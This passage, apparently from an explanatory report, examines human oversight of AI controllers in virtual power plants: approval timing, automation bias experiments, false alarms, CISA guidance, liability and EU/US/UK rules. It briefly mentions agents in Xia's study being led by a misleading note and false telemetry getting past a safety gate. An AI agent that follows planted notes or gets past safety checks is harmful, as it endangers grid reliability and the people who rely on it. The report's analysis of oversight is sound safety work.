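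A scheduler that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 schedules a day. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes eight hours, which is one person's shift. The same person could easily check one plan for the next day, or one change to the controller's limits.

### Matching oversight to the time available

On the 1 MVA island described earlier, losing 0.2 MW of supply could take the frequency from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in 0.2 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm and respond in that time. People can affect the outcome only by choosing the droop settings, device limits and gate rules beforehand.

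| Decision | Time available | Form of oversight | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting frequency or blocking an unsafe command | Fractions of a second to seconds | Limits set in advance | Test results, accurate network records and authority over the settings |
| Dispatching batteries within agreed limits | Minutes | Supervision with power to intervene | Independent readings, a few reliable alarms and a practised manual mode |
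| Adopting tomorrow's schedule, a new limit, a retrained model or the next stage of a restoration | Minutes to days | Approval of each action | Evidence from outside the AI, time to study it and authority to refuse |

An operator who needs a manager's permission to stop a dispatch may not get it in time. Operators may also hesitate because stopping a dispatch loses revenue. If a 20 MW VPP earns $500 per megawatt-hour in an emergency, stopping it for two hours costs the aggregator $20,000. Staff will be more willing to intervene if they know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

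Because staff cannot set 20,000 batteries by hand, a VPP's manual mode has to consist of a few commands for whole groups, such as holding the present output, following a fixed schedule or returning to local droop control. Staff also need to practise handing control back to the AI gradually.

### Whether a person in the loop makes the system safe

Human approval, which companies often cite as a reason to trust an AI controller, is an effective safeguard only if the person notices the controller's error, has evidence that the AI did not supply, has time to act and is willing to overrule it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into similar steps: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. If any step fails, a dangerous command gets through.

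If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, the operator stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of dangerous commands. If the operator has independent evidence only 10% of the time, that share falls to about 7%, even if the operator is just as alert and confident as before.

Independent evidence is probably the hardest condition to meet in a VPP. A person looking at the false telemetry that made Xia's conventional gate fail would have seen the same acceptable voltages. An AI agent's explanation of its own decision is not independent evidence either.

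CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. A technician in a power station can hear a failing generator, but an aggregator's employee may be hundreds of kilometres from the batteries and have to rely on a substation meter or customers' smart meters.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even an operator with good evidence may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The task was very different from control room work, but the effect of effort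 is relevant to interface design. Operators have a reason to approve a schedule if approving it takes one click and rejecting it means completing a form.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine gave paid online participants tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts performed a task from their own work. But experts can still be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer.

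The few experiments on grid control show instead that operators may ignore the AI. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that recommends ways to prevent overloads and voltage violations after a possible equipment failure. The only participant was a power-systems engineer with control-room experience. In a realistic simulated control room, he solved six scenarios with the tool and without it, in trials of about ten minutes.

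The tool did not significantly change his speed or the number of actions he took, partly because he often ignored its advice. His heart rate suggested slightly more mental effort when he had the tool. It identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, and some of its recommendations did not match normal practice. It may well be sensible to ignore such a tool, but an aggregator could not then count its advice as a safeguard.

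Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, reported later experiments with operations engineers on a simulated 118-node grid. They scored participants' actions by cost and risk, so lower scores were better. A person with AI advice scored better than the AI alone in 83% of scenarios, but worse than a person without advice in 43%.

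TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of Germany's, has put an AI tool into a working control room to recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. The tool offers several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The operator makes every decision and carries it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) stresses that such tools still need to report how uncertain their results are.

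*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use the tool. All of them completed the 11 steps of a realistic task, though four asked questions or needed help. Their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers consider moderate. The three operators who rated the workload all found it minimal.

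Viebahn and colleagues did not include any situations in which the tool gave poor advice, so the test shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they would catch its mistakes. The operators also worked without time pressure, and the researchers acknowledge that a more stressful situation could give different results. An experiment on aggregators' staff would need to include both bad advice and pressure, and no such experiment seems to have been published.

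### Alarms and unused skills

A major grid disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). An operator then has to find the few that explain what went wrong. False alarms in quiet periods can also do harm by teaching people to ignore the system.

Suppose an alarm checks all 96 schedules a day, and one schedule in 1,000 is dangerous. The alarm detects 95% of dangerous schedules but also goes off for 2% of safe ones. Over 100 days, it gives about nine correct alarms and 192 false ones, so more than 95% of its alarms are false, even though it classifies about 98% of schedules correctly. For this reason, CISA and its partners recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

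Skill loss is harder to measure. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some important tasks are so rare that a control-room employee may never perform them in a career, yet must remain able to. AI could make this harder by taking over the routine work that keeps related skills fresh. CISA also warns in its guidance that staff may lose the manual skills they need when an AI system fails.

An earlier analysis of many experiments suggested that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at handling its failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator and reported no such trade-off. This is a good reason not to assume that every expert crew will struggle when automation fails, but it is weaker evidence about skills that fade over years, because simulator exercises are short.

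An aggregator could run its fixed schedule for an hour each month, with staff giving the group commands themselves. This practice would cost little compared with a blackout, and it would keep staff familiar with manual operation and test the fallback controller.

### What official guidance recommends

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control systems, CISA and its partners wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. This does not rule out a language-model agent that drafts a schedule or summarises alarms, provided that something else decides whether an action is safe.

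Newer results make the warning look somewhat strict but not wrong. Xia's agents resisted the misleading note once their instructions included the checking procedure, but there were far too few trials to show the very low failure rate that a safety decision requires.

For AI in general, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop. They acknowledge that a problem can grow before an operator notices it. Where AI changes the control logic, they therefore recommend using fixed thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of operating state to trigger human intervention. They also recommend that operators define when a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

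Stewart and colleagues instead base the level of automation on the consequences of an error. In their approach, a customer's energy report can be heavily automated because a mistake does little harm. A high-consequence action, such as automatically disconnecting equipment to protect the grid, may need a design that combines AI with a fallback and manual control.

This approach suits VPPs better than a general preference for human approval, because the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on how many devices receive it. An aggregator might let its controller shift up to 1 MW freely, require supervision between 1 and 50 MW, and require human approval above that. The limits should be lower where many of the batteries are on one street.

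Under either approach, the grid still needs to be able to survive a bad decision. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on AI in the electricity system on 26 and 27 October 2026. Its planned topics included trust, teamwork between people and AI, and the roles people should keep during testing and use. No proceedings seem to be public yet. Before the event, planning committee member Saman Zonouz argued in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the goal should be a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it.

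### When waiting for approval causes the outage

Human approval can be dangerous if it delays an urgent action. Suppose an islanded microgrid is generating 300 kW less than it needs, and the battery covering the gap has 50 kWh left, enough for ten minutes. The AI controller recommends pausing the electric-car chargers, but the operator is dealing with another fault and takes 15 minutes to approve it. By then the microgrid has lost power, although the controller recommended the right action in time.

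An operator could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the controller may pause chargers whenever the battery has less than 20 minutes of energy left. A person still decides what the controller may do, but does so when there is time to think. Pausing a charger is also easy to reverse, so a mistaken pause does little harm.

In the Iberian blackout, Spain's operators had too little time to connect the remaining shunt reactors by hand before the grid collapsed. This is evidence for automation, but not specifically for AI, because a simple rule could have connected the reactors when the voltage passed a threshold.

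The case for AI is stronger when an operator has to weigh many possible actions at once. ERCOT argues that machine-learning tools can help its staff make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. Cassiadoro and colleagues add that boredom can cause people to make mistakes on repetitive tasks, so these tasks are good candidates for at least partial automation. Interviews and questionnaires by Svensson, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, indicate that more volatile grids have already shifted operators' work from monitoring to action. Operators who are busy acting have less time to check an AI controller.

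More autonomy is easiest to justify for actions that are urgent, limited in size and easy to reverse. It is harder to justify for reconnecting a blacked-out neighbourhood, because a mistake can cause a second blackout and there is usually time for a person to check each stage.

### Who answers for a failure

Suppose an AI controller makes too many batteries on one street export power, and the high voltage damages a neighbour's heat pump. Who pays would depend on the cause, the contracts and national law:

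| Party | Circumstances that would point to its responsibility |
|---|---|
| Device owner | The owner disabled the inverter's protective settings |
| Manufacturer | The inverter ignored its programmed limits, or a faulty update changed them |
| Aggregator | The aggregator exceeded the agreed export or put an inadequately tested model in charge |
| AI supplier | The model did not perform as promised, or the supplier concealed a known fault |
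| Grid operator | The operator allowed too much export because its records gave the wrong cable resistance |

Several of these could be true at once. In the Hornsdale case, which involved no AI, Tesla installed the update with the wrong setting, but the court penalised the company that owned the battery and offered its services to the market. An aggregator that sells services in its own name could expect similar treatment. It would then have to recover its losses from the AI supplier, if the contract allowed that.

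*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. Having an employee click "approve" on 96 schedules a day may satisfy neither condition. Blaming that employee would overlook the role of the people who chose the model, set its limits and decided how many schedules one person should check.

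Good records make it easier to find the real cause of a failure. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. They also advise buyers to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to describe the AI inside a product, disclose signs that it can give improper advice and let the operator switch it off. Small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Stewart and colleagues also warn about suppliers that do not survive in the long term, and a contract with an insolvent supplier, as GivEnergy now is, may offer little protection.

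In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by it can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The neighbour with the damaged heat pump might have a claim, but an aggregator that lost only revenue would have to rely on its contracts.

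### Which companies the rules cover

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. They apply only to the kinds of company that NERC registers. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that one standard requires transmission operators, and the organisations that balance and coordinate the grid, to list their critical real-time tasks and check that staff can perform them. An aggregator has no such duty unless it also fills one of those roles.

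NERC's registration criteria, which federal regulators approved in 2024, cover inverter-based plants of at least 20 MVA that connect through a common point at 60 kV or more. VPPs fall outside these criteria mainly because home batteries connect at thousands of separate points and at much lower voltages, so even a 1 GW fleet of them can remain exempt. The average North American VPP, at 19 MW, is also just below the size threshold. Utilities and regional markets can still impose requirements through contracts and market rules.

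Britain plans to license load controllers, its term for companies that remotely adjust customers' electricity use, under powers in the Energy Act 2023. A separate cybersecurity bill, introduced in November 2025, would add duties for those able to control at least 300 MW, equivalent to 60,000 home batteries of 5 kW each. A company controlling only the roughly 200 MW of GivEnergy systems described earlier would fall below the threshold.

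The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, explicitly covers companies that provide aggregation, demand response or energy storage. It generally applies only if a company has at least 50 employees, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A software company with 30 employees and a turnover of €8 million could therefore control hundreds of megawatts and be exempt, unless its government designated it. Further EU rules from 2024 apply to companies whose failure could seriously affect electricity flows between countries, but few small aggregators could have that effect.

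Equipment makers face separate duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their connected products. The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. These rules could make inverters and their software safer even where the aggregator is too small to be covered by NIS2.

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply, with no minimum size in megawatts. A supplier of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data and design it so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias and stop it. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

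It is less clear whether a VPP's controller qualifies. The Act's general definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, but its explanatory introduction describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. On that narrower reading, a learned runtime gate might be high-risk while the model that dispatches the batteries is not. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so companies need to check which date now applies.

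Size thresholds spare small companies the expense of compliance, but they tend to leave out microgrids, where even a small error can cause a blackout. Thresholds applied to each company separately also miss the risk that many companies rely on the same software. If 100 aggregators, each running a 19 MW VPP, bought the same faulty forecasting model, they could make the same mistake with a combined 1.9 GW, although no single aggregator would look important to a regulator.
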